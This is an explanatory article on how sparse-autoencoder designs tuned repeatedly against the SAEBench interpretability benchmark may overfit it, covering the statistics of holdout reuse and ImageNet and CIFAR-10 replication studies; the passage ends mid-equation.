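# Overfitting interpretability tools to a fixed benchmark through repeated design choices

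## What are sparse autoencoders, and how does a benchmark guide their design?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger network, usually a language model, as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Interpretability researchers, who study what neural networks compute internally, use SAEs to see which concepts a model represents while it reads a piece of text. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) introduced a public suite of eight evaluations as a common standard, and designers now use it to compare the many kinds of SAE. They usually change a design, score it on the suite and keep the change if the scores improve. Because the suite stays the same each round, the surviving designs may come to suit its particular texts and labels, which would make their reported gains larger than the real ones.

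Researchers still regularly use SAEs in late 2026. In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) call them widely used and score them with four families of SAEBench metrics. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) applies them to reasoning in language models. Researchers also keep proposing new designs, including those in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) and *Addressing the Concept Faithfulness Gap through Probe-Guided Sparse Autoencoders* (Malandri, Mercorio and Serino, 2026).

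### Why activations are hard to read

A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words), and each of its layers produces an activation for every token, a list of numbers that later layers use. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, the list has 2,304 entries. These lists are hard to interpret because a single entry often responds to several unrelated concepts, such as French text and medical topics.

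*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) offers an explanation based on small networks that have to embed, for example, five features (concepts that an input may or may not contain) in only two dimensions. When the features are sparse, meaning that few of them occur at once, a network can store more features than it has dimensions, though the features then overlap somewhat. If large language models do the same, their concepts lie along directions in the space of activations, and there are more of these directions than the space has dimensions. An SAE is an attempt to find those directions without knowing in advance what they are.

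### How an SAE decomposes an activation

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation $x$ into a much longer list $h$, whose entries are the latents, and the decoder tries to rebuild $x$ from them. In the basic version,

$$h = \text{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D h + b_D,$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and each column of $W_D$ is one direction in the dictionary. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

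$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|h\|_1.$$

The left-hand term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The right-hand term is the sum of the latents' sizes, weighted by $\lambda$, and it pushes most latents to zero. The SAE's L0, the usual measure of sparsity, is the average number of latents active at once. The SAEs that Karvonen and colleagues trained have roughly 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents, of which a few dozen to a few hundred are active on a typical token.

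A small invented example shows the mechanism and its main weakness. Suppose a model stores three concepts in two numbers, with French text along the direction (1, 0), legal text along (0.6, 0.8) and computer code along (0, 1), each with strength 5 when present. A legal document then produces the activation 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). Let the SAE have one latent per concept, with exactly these directions in both encoder and decoder. The encoder multiplies the activation by each direction, giving 3 for French, 5 for legal and 4 for code. The legal latent correctly has the highest value, but the other two are also large because their directions overlap with the legal one. If all three stayed active, the decoder would return (6, 8), double the true activation.

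Adding a bias of −4 to each latent fixes that. The values become −1, 1 and 0, and ReLU sets the negative one to 0, so only the legal latent remains active and L0 is 1. But its value is now 1 when it should be 5. The reconstruction is (0.6, 0.8), the squared error is 2.4² + 3.2² = 16, and the total loss is 16 + λ. Larger encoder weights could bring the value back to 5, but only for a concept that always appears at the same strength.

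### The main designs

Much of the design work since 2024 has addressed this conflict between silencing the wrong latents and measuring the right one correctly. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) replaces the penalty term with a TopK rule, which keeps the $k$ largest latents and sets the rest to zero. With $k = 1$, the toy SAE above keeps its latent value of 5 and reconstructs (3, 4) exactly. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) uses JumpReLU, which gives each latent its own learned threshold. Values below the threshold become zero and values above it pass unchanged, so a threshold of 4.5 would also solve the toy case. The JumpReLU loss penalises L0 itself. Because a tiny shift in a threshold usually leaves this loss unchanged, training has to use an indirect estimate of the gradient.

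TopK forces every activation to use the same number of latents, however much it contains. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, relaxed this constraint by keeping the $n \times k$ largest latents across a batch of $n$ activations. In their test, some activations used a single latent and others used more than 80.

Matryoshka SAEs deal with a different fault, one that sparsity itself causes. If an SAE has a latent for words that begin with E and another for "elephant", it can save one active latent by switching the general one off whenever the specific one is on. The result is a latent for "begins with E, except elephant". Researchers call this feature absorption, and it makes a latent's apparent meaning unreliable. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the loss to a sum over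 nested dictionaries,

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \|x - \hat{x}_m\|_2^2 + \alpha \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}},$$

where $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents alone and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$ is an auxiliary term. The earliest latents have to reconstruct the activation without help from the later ones, so they tend to settle on general concepts and leave the specialised ones to the rest.

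A designer can therefore vary the activation rule, the sparsity penalty and the structure of the loss, as well as plainer settings such as the number of latents, the target L0, the learning rate and the starting weights. Gao and colleagues found that, without countermeasures, up to 90% of latents could go "dead", meaning they stopped activating altogether. A better initialisation and an auxiliary loss reduced the share to 7%, even in an SAE with 16 million latents. In more recent work, *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* keeps the BatchTopK rule and adds a separate timescale for each feature. Malandri and colleagues add to the training loss the error of a small classifier that predicts a labelled concept from the latents, so the SAE's training itself uses the kind of labels that benchmarks use.

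### Why designers rely on proxy metrics

The training loss already provides a number for comparing designs, and Karvonen and colleagues observe that most papers on new SAEs had mainly compared reconstruction error at a given sparsity. Gao and colleagues point out that low reconstruction error at a given sparsity cannot be the real goal, because an SAE with unlimited latents could assign a separate one to every possible activation. It would reconstruct everything perfectly with an L0 of 1, but its dictionary would explain nothing.

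Researchers want a dictionary whose latents match the features the language model uses, but nobody has a list of those features. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, gives this as the reason benchmarking SAEs is harder than most evaluation in machine learning. Except on artificial data such as SynthSAEBench, where the experimenter plants the features, designers have only proxy metrics, which are measurable scores that stand in for the quality of interest. The choice of proxy can determine which design scores best. In the comparison by Karvonen and colleagues, Matryoshka SAEs scored slightly worse than TopK and BatchTopK on the old measure of reconstruction against sparsity, but better than every other design on five of the eight metrics.

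### What SAEBench measures

One of the eight evaluations is the old measure itself. It reports L0 together with "loss recovered", which compares three runs of the language model: one untouched, one with the SAE's reconstruction in place of the activation, and one with zeros in its place. If $H_{\text{orig}}$, $H^*$ and $H_0$ are the model's errors at predicting the next token in those three runs, the score is

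$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}.$$

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and one that is no better than deleting the activation scores 0.

Automated interpretability tests whether a latent has a meaning that can be put into words. A language model, gpt4o-mini, reads passages on which the latent is active and writes a description. A judge model then sees 14 unlabelled passages, ten random and four on which the latent is active, and uses the description to predict which ones activate the latent. The score is the accuracy of those predictions.

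Sparse probing tests how well a few latents capture a human-labelled concept, such as whether a biography describes a nurse. The evaluation finds the $k$ latents whose average values differ most between positive and negative examples, trains a probe (a simple linear classifier) on those latents alone, and reports its accuracy on test examples. High accuracy at $k = 1$ means that one latent nearly captures the concept. The absorption metric also uses probes, but to recognise a token's first letter. For "starts with S", it trains a reference probe on the raw activations, finds the SAE's main latents for that letter, and measures how much other latents contribute to the reference probe's direction in place of the main ones.

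The remaining four evaluations interfere with latents and observe the consequences. For spurious correlation removal (SCR), a classifier learns to tell professors from nurses on a biased sample in which every professor is male and every nurse female, so it picks up gender as well as profession. The evaluation then sets the latents most associated with gender to zero and measures accuracy on a balanced sample:

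$$\frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}},$$

where the three accuracies are those of the classifier after the removal, of the classifier before it, and of a classifier trained on the right concept from the start. If removal raised accuracy from 60% to 75% and the ideal classifier reached 95%, the score would be 15/35, or about 0.43. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) extends the idea to several classes. It zeroes the latents most relevant to one class, say dentists, and subtracts the damage to the other classes' probes from the damage to the dentist probe.

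RAVEL, which Karvonen and colleagues adapted from earlier work, transfers latent values from one entity to another. With a good SAE, an experimenter should be able to make the model say that Paris is in Japan but still say that the city's language is French. The score averages how well the transfer changes the intended attribute and how well it preserves the others. The unlearning evaluation selects latents that are active on texts about dangerous biology but rarely active on ordinary text, then sets them to negative values. The score improves as the model's accuracy on biology questions falls, provided that the model keeps more than 99% of its accuracy in unrelated subjects.

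| Evaluation | Source of the data | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| L0 and loss recovered | OpenWebText | 32,000 passages for L0, 3,200 for loss recovered |
| Automated interpretability | The Pile, a large text corpus | 1,000 latents, 14 test passages for each |
| Sparse probing | Bias in Bios (professions), Amazon Reviews, Europarl (languages), GitHub (programming languages), AG News (topics) | 35 yes-or-no tasks, each with 4,000 training and 1,000 test examples |
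| Feature absorption | English-letter tokens in the model's vocabulary | 80% for training, 20% for testing |
| SCR | Bias in Bios, Amazon Reviews | Four pairs of classes from each; 4,000 training and 1,000 test texts |
| TPP | Bias in Bios, Amazon Reviews | Five classes from each; 4,000 training and 1,000 test texts |
| RAVEL | Facts about cities and Nobel laureates | Three attributes for each type; 7,000 training and 3,000 test examples |
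| Unlearning | WMDP-bio (biology), WikiText, four subjects from the MMLU exam questions | 1,024 passages each of biology and ordinary text, plus the questions |

SCR and TPP take all their data from Bias in Bios and Amazon Reviews, and sparse probing takes part of its data from them, so these three metrics are not fully independent.

Karvonen and colleagues also trained more than 200 SAEs as baselines, in seven designs, on two language models: Gemma-2-2B at layer 12 and the much smaller Pythia-160M at layer 8. They concentrate on Gemma because the smaller model probably represents concepts such as professions and demographics only weakly. One of their requirements for the suite is that all metrics be "deterministic and reproducible", so that comparisons between designs are fair. This is sensible, although several scores do change with the random seed. It also means that a design from 2025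 and one from late 2026 are tested on the same biographies and product reviews, so every designer who uses the suite encounters any oddities in those texts.

### The 113-dataset probing metric

After publication the maintainers added a ninth evaluation, a larger version of sparse probing called sae-probes. It comes from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which uses 113 yes-or-no classification datasets to test whether SAEs help with a practical task. The questions include whether a headline ran on the front page, whether one sentence logically follows from another, whether an address is in Manhattan, and whether an athlete plays basketball. Each dataset has at least 100 test examples, and the average is 1,945.

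The method reads the activation at the last token only, whereas SAEBench's original probing averages over the whole passage. It also differs in using cross-validation (repeated splits of the training data) to decide how strongly to regularise each probe. The package's documentation, *SAE Probes Benchmark*, recommends the "normal" setting for standard use, with variants for scarce or unbalanced training data, and its worked example uses the familiar layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Chanin contrasts the 113 datasets with the original's five. The gap is smaller when counted in tasks, because the original splits its five datasets into 35 tasks, while each of the 113 is a single task.

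### One turn of the design loop

Karvonen and colleagues list "tuning training hyperparameters" among the purposes of SAEBench, along with measuring the progress of new training methods and choosing an SAE for a given job. The software's documentation, *SAE Bench*, invites users to change an existing SAE implementation, train the new version and compare it with the baselines, so the benchmark is intended to be used in this loop of design and testing.

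Suppose a designer suspects that a Matryoshka SAE would do better with a different number of nested dictionaries. The designer changes only that setting and trains new SAEs, ideally at several levels of sparsity. Karvonen and colleagues recommend an L0 range of 20 to 200, because many of the scores vary with sparsity and a design might otherwise look better merely because more latents are active. They trained their own baselines at six sparsity targets, using 500 million tokens of text per SAE. The designer then runs the full benchmark suite, which takes about 115 minutes per SAE on a single consumer graphics card, after about three hours of setup, so six SAEs need a little under 15 hours. Finally, the designer plots the new scores against the old ones and decides whether to keep the change. If it is kept, the next change builds on it, often made by someone else. Chanin describes progress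 in SAE design as an accumulation of such small comparisons.

A designer with mixed results has to judge which improvements count. Karvonen and colleagues argue that no meaningful single score can combine the eight metrics, and several metrics come in more than one version. For example, SCR and TPP each have six settings for the number of latents to remove.

A comparison can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to repeated testing. In *SAEBench*, the post announcing the beta version, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) reported that TopK and JumpReLU SAEs had much more feature absorption than the older ReLU design. For the full release they improved their training of ReLU SAEs, and the ReLU design then showed the most absorption. They attribute the earlier result to a high share of dead latents.

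### Training, validation and holdout data

Machine-learning researchers normally keep three kinds of data separate. They use training data to set a model's weights, and validation data to choose between versions of the model with different sizes, learning rates or designs. They use a final holdout set only once, to estimate how well the finished model will perform on new data.

SAEBench trains each sparse-probing classifier on 4,000 examples and scores it on 1,000 others. In the standard recipe, the SAE itself is trained on unlabelled text, without the probe labels. But designers see the test scores and use them to choose between SAE designs, which makes the 1,000 test examples validation data for that choice. Karvonen and colleagues don't describe a further set that designers should leave untouched until the end. The sae-probes metric has the same gap, because its cross-validation keeps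 test data out of the choice of probe settings but not out of the choice of SAE. The unlearning evaluation adds a selection step of its own, trying 16 combinations of settings on each SAE and reporting the lowest biology accuracy among those that pass the check on other subjects.

Kantamneni and colleagues warn that someone who built probes from a large set of SAEs and picked the best by test score could wrongly conclude that SAEs beat simpler methods. In their main experiments, they therefore picked the method by validation score and only then used the test data. But to narrow down the available SAEs beforehand, they compared average test scores across all 113 datasets and chose the least sparse SAEs at three sizes. This step could only have made the SAEs look better, and they still failed to beat the baselines consistently, so the negative conclusion holds. An improvement reported after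 the same step could be a result of the selection.

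## How can repeated testing on one holdout set mislead a designer?

The size of such a selection effect depends on the number of designs tested, the number of test items, and whether earlier scores influenced later designs. Statisticians have worked out limits for each case, usually for the simplest kind of test, in which the holdout set has $n$ items, a design gets each one right or wrong, and its score is the share it gets right. Its true accuracy is the share it would get right over an endless supply of items of the same kind. The formulas below apply to SAEBench's probing accuracies but would need adapting for ratios such as its SCR score.

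### Designs fixed before anyone sees a score

Suppose a designer writes down $k$ designs and only then draws the test items. For any one design, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits the chance that the score misses the true accuracy by more than $\varepsilon$:

$$P(|\text{score} - \text{true accuracy}| > \varepsilon) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

With 1,000 items and $\varepsilon = 0.064$, this chance is about 1 in 2,000. The chance that at least one of $k$ designs misses by that much is at most $k$ times as large, even if their errors are related. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, a paper on leaderboards for machine-learning competitions, therefore give a limit of $2ke^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$ for the whole list. Setting this equal to a tolerated failure probability $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives

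$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For 100 designs, 1,000 items and $\delta = 0.05$, $\varepsilon$ is about 0.064. There is then at least a 95% chance that all 100 scores are within 6.4 percentage points of their true values.

The limit grows slowly with the length of the list, from 0.043 for a single design to 0.094 for a million, because it depends on $k$ only through its logarithm. The order of testing doesn't affect the limit, and the designer may look at the scores along the way. The only condition is that nothing about the test items influenced the list.

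### Designs that depend on earlier scores

The usual design loop breaks that condition. In Blum and Hardt's notation, each new design $f_t$ is a function of the earlier designs and their scores $R$:

$$f_t = \mathcal{A}(f_1, R_1, \ldots, f_{t-1}, R_{t-1}).$$

Hoeffding's inequality treats the design as fixed and the items as random, but $f_t$ depends on the items through the earlier scores. A bound that counts only the tested designs is therefore no longer valid, because a different draw of items would have produced different scores and led the designer to test other designs. The calculation has to cover those designs too.

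Blum and Hardt show how much damage this can do with a deliberately silly strategy. The holdout set has $n$ hidden yes-or-no labels, and a participant who knows nothing about the task can submit lists of answers and see their scores. The participant does the following:

1. Submit $k$ lists of random guesses.
2. Keep the lists that score at least one half.
3. For each item, take the majority answer among the kept lists, and submit the result.

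Suppose a participant submits 100 random lists of answers to 1,000 items and keeps the lists that score above 0.5. A random list scores 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.016, so the participant keeps roughly 50 lists, with an average score of about 0.513. Each kept list is only slightly better than chance on these items, but a majority vote across them is right on about 57%. On new items the vote would be right on 50%, because the participant still knows nothing about the task.

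Blum and Hardt prove that the false gain is at least of order $\sqrt{k/n}$. Here $\sqrt{k/n}$ is about 0.32, but the theorem does not specify the constant factor. For the plain version above, that factor is roughly 0.23, so the gain is 0.07. A participant could raise the gain to about 0.12 by reversing the answers of the discarded lists and giving more weight to lists with extreme scores. Even the plain version's gain exceeds the 0.064 limit that holds for 100 fixed designs.

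In their simulation, Blum and Hardt scored submissions on 4,000 labels and held back another 8,000. The attack produced a strongly inflated score on the 4,000 but did no better than chance on the other 8,000. The gain is still of the same order if each reported score is off by up to $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is about 0.03 for 1,000 items.

This kind of overfitting can happen without a long back-and-forth with the test set. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) point out in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* that, in their improved version of the attack, only the last submission depends on any score. The random lists could therefore all be submitted at once.

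### How close is this to what designers do?

An SAE designer can't choose a probe's answer to each test item. Changing the activation rule or the sparsity penalty alters thousands of latents, and the effect on any one biography or product review is hard to foresee. Feldman and colleagues similarly think that a well-intentioned researcher in image classification is unlikely to carry out such an attack by accident.

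They also found that having more possible labels slows this kind of overfitting. In their worst-case analysis, reaching a given false gain with $m$ classes takes at least about $m$ times as many queries as with two. They tested this on ImageNet, a benchmark with 50,000 test images and 1,000 classes, and gave the attack the outputs of a network that was already 75.1% accurate to use as prior information about the labels. The attack gained only 0.42 percentage points after 5,200 queries. Restricting it to the 10,000 images on which the network was least confident raised the gain to 1.44 points. The gain rose to 3.0 points when the attack also chose only between the network's two most likely labels for each image, which makes the problem nearly binary.

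SAEBench's 35 probing tasks and the 113 tasks in sae-probes all have yes-or-no answers, so they lack the protection against overfitting that many classes give. They are still protected by the fact that nobody designs an SAE by voting on labels.

A closer parallel to the design loop is an example from Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*. An analyst has $n$ samples, each with $d$ measured attributes that are all pure noise. For each attribute, the analyst checks whether its average in the sample is positive or negative, then gives it a matching sign in one combined model. Every possible model has a true value of zero. The expected score of this one is

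$$\sqrt{\frac{2d}{\pi n}},$$

or about 0.25 for 100 attributes and 1,000 samples, in units of the standard deviation of a single sample. A model fixed in advance would have a standard error of only 0.03, so the useless model scores about eight standard errors above zero.

The attributes are like 100 design switches that make no real difference, and the analyst is like a designer who sets each switch to whichever position scored higher and then combines the settings. Each decision looks harmless, but the lucky gains add up. Real design changes interact, and many of them barely move the score, so designers should expect a gain far smaller than eight standard errors in practice. The example still shows why a long series of small accepted improvements deserves more suspicion than a single comparison with the same total gain.

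Statisticians have known a version of this problem since 1983 as Freedman's paradox. Someone picks the variables that look significant in a dataset, fits a regression to them on the same data, and finds significant relationships where none exist. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) concludes from this that ordinary significance levels don't account for the many analyses a researcher could have run or left out.

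### Picking the best of many equal designs

A score can also be too high without any accumulation. Suppose 100 designs all have a true accuracy of 80%, and a designer tests each on the same 1,000 items. Each score has a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the highest of the 100 scores is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the true accuracy, so the top design scores about 83.2%. The reported three-point gain is entirely noise, even though the designer has done nothing dishonest.

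The 3.2 points in this case are well within the fixed-list limit of 6.4. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, note that correcting for multiple tests is easy when the full set of candidates is known and independent of the holdout data. But the correction needs a complete count of $k$, including the variants that never appeared in a paper.

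The inflation is usually smaller than 2.5 standard deviations, partly because similar designs tend to fail on the same items, which makes their scores correlated. If the correlation is 0.9, the winner's expected inflation drops from 3.2 points to about 1.0. Blum and Hardt saw strong correlation among the 50 best entries in a Kaggle competition on photo quality, which they attribute to related classifiers failing on roughly the same labels. SAE designs that differ in one setting should be at least as similar to each other as those classifiers were.

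Selection also misleads less when the designs really do differ in accuracy. If their true accuracies vary about as much as the noise does, half of the winner's expected lead over the average design is real. If they vary three times as much, nine tenths of it is. Selection therefore misleads most when a field has matured and the remaining improvements are small compared with the noise.

The table compares the three calculations for 1,000 yes-or-no items and a true accuracy of 50%, where sampling noise is largest. The middle column assumes independent errors.

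| Number of designs or lists ($k$) | Limit for a fixed list, 95% confidence | Expected inflation of the best of $k$ | Expected false gain from the majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.055 | 0.024 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 0.064 | 0.040 | 0.07 |
| 1,000 | 0.073 | 0.051 | 0.21 |

Going from 10 tests to 1,000 roughly doubles the score inflation from picking the best result, but multiplies the inflation from combining results by about ten. How unreliable a benchmark becomes therefore depends much more on how people use the scores than on how many they request.

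### Counting the bits that reach a design

Although the number of tested designs gives no valid limit for an adaptive process, the number of designs that the process could have produced still does. If a description of $b$ bits is enough to identify any possible outcome, there are at most $2^b$ outcomes. The fixed-list argument then applies to all of them at once. Since only inflated scores are a concern here, the one-sided version of Hoeffding's inequality suffices, and with probability at least $1 - \delta$ the gap between score and true accuracy is at most

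$$\sqrt{\frac{b \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Dwork and colleagues prove more generally that if an analysis would go wrong with probability at most $\beta$ for any fixed input, then letting the input depend on $b$ bits of earlier results raises that probability to at most $2^b\beta$.

If a designer tries 100 changes on a 1,000-item benchmark and learns only whether to keep or discard each one, there are $2^{100}$ possible histories, so $b = 100$ and the limit is 0.19. If the designer keeps at most five changes, there are only about 79 million possible histories, or 26 bits, and the limit falls to 0.10. A designer who studies the exact scores could learn up to ten bits per round, because a score on 1,000 items has 1,001 possible values. After 100 such rounds, the limit is 0.59, which is too large to be useful for an accuracy.

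But only the final design matters. If it is one of about a million combinations of standard settings, twenty bits identify it, and the limit is 0.09 however many rounds the designer went through and however closely they studied the scores. This holds only if the menu of settings existed before the test items and the designer doesn't pick a lucky set of starting weights by its test score, since that choice would add bits.

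To decide which information counts towards a published design's description length, Arora and Zhang (2021), in *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, imagine a referee who knows everything the field had learned before the test set was created, but nothing discovered since. The description length is the length of the shortest message that would let this referee reproduce the result. "Train with momentum 0.9" is enough for a technique that researchers already understood. Batch normalisation, which came after ImageNet's test set, needs a full explanation because it may have become popular through its good scores on such test sets. The message can leave out the millions of trained weights, since the referee would retrain the network from a new random start.

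By Arora and Zhang's count, ResNet-152, a leading image classifier of 2015, needs only 426 bits. Its measured error on 50,000 ImageNet images was 4.49%, where an answer counted as correct if the true label was among the network's top five. Using a tighter inequality than the one above, which exploits the low error rate, they conclude with 95% confidence that the true error is at most 7.39%.

The count involves judgement. It assumes that the referee already knows AlexNet, the 2012 network from which ResNet inherited much of its training procedure, because AlexNet's developers had worked with an earlier dataset. Without that assumption, the description grows to 729 bits and the limit to 8.49%. Measuring English at ten bits per word, instead of the main count's one bit per character, gives 556 bits and a limit of 7.89% with AlexNet included. Under each of these choices, a large network can still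 have a short recipe, and the recipe is the part that years of testing have shaped.

The same reasoning should apply to SAE architectures, which can also be described briefly. A referee whose knowledge of the field ended in mid-2024 would understand an instruction to use TopK, but would need a few lines of explanation for the nested loss of a Matryoshka SAE. The result would only be an upper limit, so a gap of 0.09 could be possible without being likely. Two designs with equally long descriptions would get the same limit, even if only one had been tuned to the benchmark.

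### Limits on any way of answering

The holdout set described so far returns exact averages. Whoever runs a benchmark could instead add noise to the averages or report fewer of them, as methods such as Thresholdout and the Ladder do. There are proven limits on how well any such method can work.

Hardt and Ullman (2014), in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard*, consider an algorithm, called an "oracle", that holds $n$ samples from a population and answers questions about it. Each question asks what fraction of the population has some property, such as being labeled correctly by a given classifier. The answer must be within a small fixed error of the true fraction, and the fraction in the sample may not be that close. If the analyst fixes all the questions in advance, the sample fractions remain accurate for a number of questions that grows almost exponentially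 with $n$.

Hardt and Ullman prove that no computationally efficient oracle working from a sample of $n$ data points can stay accurate on $n^{3+o(1)}$ adaptive questions (slightly more than $n^3$). The proof assumes, as most of modern cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. It also requires data with enough dimensions, because if the number of possible data points were small compared with $n$, the sample would resemble the population so closely that every average would be accurate.

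The proof constructs an analyst who knows the population but not which samples the oracle holds. The analyst identifies these samples one at a time with a fingerprinting code, a tool for tracing pirated films. A distributor puts a different pattern of marks in each customer's copy, and can then trace an illegal copy even if several customers combined theirs to make it. In the proof, the oracle's answers correspond to the illegal copy, and the analyst uses their pattern to identify a sample used to produce them. Identifying one sample takes about $n^2$ questions. The analyst then excludes that sample from later questions and starts again, so $n$ rounds take about $n^3$ questions. By then the analyst has identified almost all of the oracle's samples, and can easily find a question that the oracle answers inaccurately.

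*Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) lowered the limit to order $n^2$ with a code that adjusts its marks as the answers come in, so that it exposes nearly the whole sample in one continuous process. This limit is essentially the lowest possible, because Dwork and colleagues had already found an efficient method that answers about $n^2$ adaptive questions by adding noise to each answer. Answering with exact averages can fail after a number of questions only proportional to $n$. An oracle with unlimited computing time can do much better on data of moderate dimension, but Steinke and Ullman show that unlimited computing doesn't help when the dimension is around $n^2$.

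These theorems rule out a holdout set that anyone can safely query forever, but they are much less relevant to a typical SAE project. For 1,000 items, $n^2$ is a million, though the theorems leave constant factors open and so don't give a precise cut-off. Dwork and colleagues point out that the proofs also rely on an adversary who knows the true distribution, and a designer who knew that wouldn't need a benchmark. Blum and Hardt suggest that ordinary use is safer because researchers who only check whether their latest model clearly beats the previous best already limit how much they learn from the test set, much as the Ladder would.

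### Four faults that look alike

A benchmark gain can also be misleading for reasons the mathematics above doesn't cover. Suppose a change to an SAE raises its probing score from 0.80 to 0.83, but its users notice no improvement. At least four faults could be responsible, and they need different remedies.

The design may suit the particular items in the test set. Perhaps the 1,000 test biographies include an unusual number of short ones, and the designer has repeatedly accepted changes that favour latents that work on short texts. Running the evaluation again on the same biographies would show the same gain, but the gain would shrink on a new sample from the same collection. This is adaptive overfitting in the strict sense, and the drop on the new sample is the adaptivity gap.

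The designer may also have selected on evaluation noise. Some SAEBench scores change with the random seed, so the best of many scores is usually a lucky one. A second run with another seed would reveal this with little extra work. This is not adaptive overfitting, because the holdout set is still as accurate as before and only the recorded score is wrong. Fixing the seed makes the benchmark deterministic, which hides the variation between runs but doesn't remove the luck. If everyone uses the same seed and it determines which examples the evaluation draws, the distinction from adaptive overfitting disappears, because those examples become the test set and designs can adapt to them over time.

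Training involves similar luck, because two SAEs with the same architecture differ when they start from different random weights. A designer who trains several and reports the best may describe that SAE correctly but overstate how well the architecture generally performs.

Fitting a tool to one model or layer is a different problem. Most SAEBench comparisons use layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, and a threshold or sparsity level that works well there may not help on a larger model. New biographies wouldn't reveal this, because the gain is real for that layer, however many texts are tested. The loss comes from changing the kind of test, so it is a distribution gap. It is clearer to keep this separate from overfitting, because adding texts doesn't make up for testing too few models. One could stretch the definition of overfitting by treating models as test items, and a benchmark with one main model would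 then have a sample size of one.

In the blog post *train test split* (2025), the machine-learning researcher Ben Recht similarly divides overfitting into three kinds. Statistical overfitting is the ordinary error of any finite test set, adaptive overfitting comes from looking at the test set too often, and contextual overfitting arises when new data differ from the training data. Fitting one layer is a case of contextual overfitting.

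Recht's categories leave out the possibility that the metric measures the wrong thing. An SAE could let a probe recognise nurses from a single latent and still poorly capture how the language model represents professions. In that case the score is accurate and will stay high on new texts, new seeds and perhaps new models. This is a problem of construct validity, meaning whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) examines this question for machine learning as a whole, where researchers justify a new algorithm largely by showing that it beats the best existing score.

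| Fault | Same items, new seed | New items of the same kind | New model or layer | Adaptive overfitting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting the particular items | Gain remains | Gain shrinks | Uncertain | Yes |
| Selecting on evaluation noise | Gain shrinks | Gain shrinks | Gain shrinks | Only if the seed is always the same |
| Fitting one model or layer | Gain remains | Gain remains | Gain shrinks | No |
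| Measuring the wrong thing | Gain remains | Gain remains | Gain may remain | No |

People often use "overfitting to the benchmark" for all of these. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) summarises a common criticism that researchers overfit by building models that exploit artifacts in the data. Testing on fresh data from the same source would remove only the artifacts specific to the original sample. If an artifact runs through the whole source, as when nearly every nurse's biography mentions a hospital, fresh biographies will contain it too and the score will stay inflated.

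## What happened when other machine-learning test sets were reused for years?

By 2019, image-recognition researchers had been tuning their designs against the same few test sets for almost ten years. If this had caused overfitting close to the theoretical worst case, the test sets should have stopped being useful. Several groups checked this by scoring existing models on items that no designer had used for tuning. They found much less adaptive overfitting than the theory allows, although accuracies often fell for other reasons. The evidence from language models is less reassuring and harder to interpret, because the test questions may have been in the models' training data.

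### New test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a smaller benchmark of tiny pictures in ten classes, in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). Images that the original creators had split off at random and kept hidden would have been ideal, but the researchers knew of none, so they repeated the original collection process as closely as they could.

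For CIFAR-10, the researchers went back to Tiny Images, the larger collection from which the benchmark came. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), an earlier paper on the CIFAR-10 replication, explains that Tiny Images has much finer labels than CIFAR-10, which helped the researchers keep the new images similar to the old ones. Two of them then did the job of the original student labellers and produced a test set of 2,000 images.

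For ImageNet, they took photographs from Flickr, uploaded in roughly the same period as the originals, and hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each worker saw a grid of 48 images and picked the ones that showed a given object. At least ten workers judged each image, and its selection frequency was the share who picked it. The grids also contained original test images, so the researchers could estimate selection frequencies for the old test set. They then sampled 10,000 new images whose selection frequencies matched those of the original test images.

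Every model tested did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. When a model only needed to have the right label among its top five answers, the best ImageNet model's accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, a drop equal to about five years of progress.

But the models stayed in almost the same order, and their new accuracies followed a straight line. On ImageNet the line was

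$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11 \times \text{old accuracy} - 20.2\%,$$

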